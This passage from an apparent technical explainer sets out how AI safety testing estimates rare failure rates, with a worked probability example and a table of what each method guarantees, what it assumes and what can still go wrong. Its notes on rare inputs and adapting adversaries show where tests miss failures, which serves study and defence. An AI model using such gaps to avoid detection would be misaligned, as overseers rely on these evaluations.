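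The second assumption can fail even if the distribution doesn't change. Suppose one query in 20,000 succeeds 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of missing all such queries, but 90,000 deployment queries have a 99% chance of including at least one. The line in the example would still give a forecast of about 2% for the worst query. A sampling bound on the share of riskier queries would remain valid, because it does not limit how risky those queries are.

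Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the distribution between testing and deployment, and they note that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

### Guarantees and assumptions compared

All of these methods also depend on the judge being right.

| What the team gets | What it assumes | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on the average failure rate, such as 0.1% after 3,000 clean tests | Independent draws from the distribution that users will follow | A rare input can fail every time, and attackers choose their own inputs |
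| A limit on the share of inputs riskier than the riskiest one drawn | The same, with enough runs per input to measure f | The remaining share can be arbitrarily risky |
| An interval for the risk of a random conversation | Conversations follow the stated graph and sampling rule | Other questions or strategies may work better |
| A sampled maximum that is probably within ε of the true one | Near-worst inputs fill a known, non-negligible share of the region | Every sample can miss a narrow spike |
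| An importance-sampling estimate of a rare failure | The altered distribution reaches every important kind of failure | The estimate can be far too low, or zero |
| An estimate of a rare failure from activations | The fitted or recombined activations have the right tail | The estimate can be too high or too low |
| A forecast of the worst query in a large deployment | The tail stays on the fitted line, and the test set contains the riskiest kinds of query | A rare kind of query can be far worse than the forecast |
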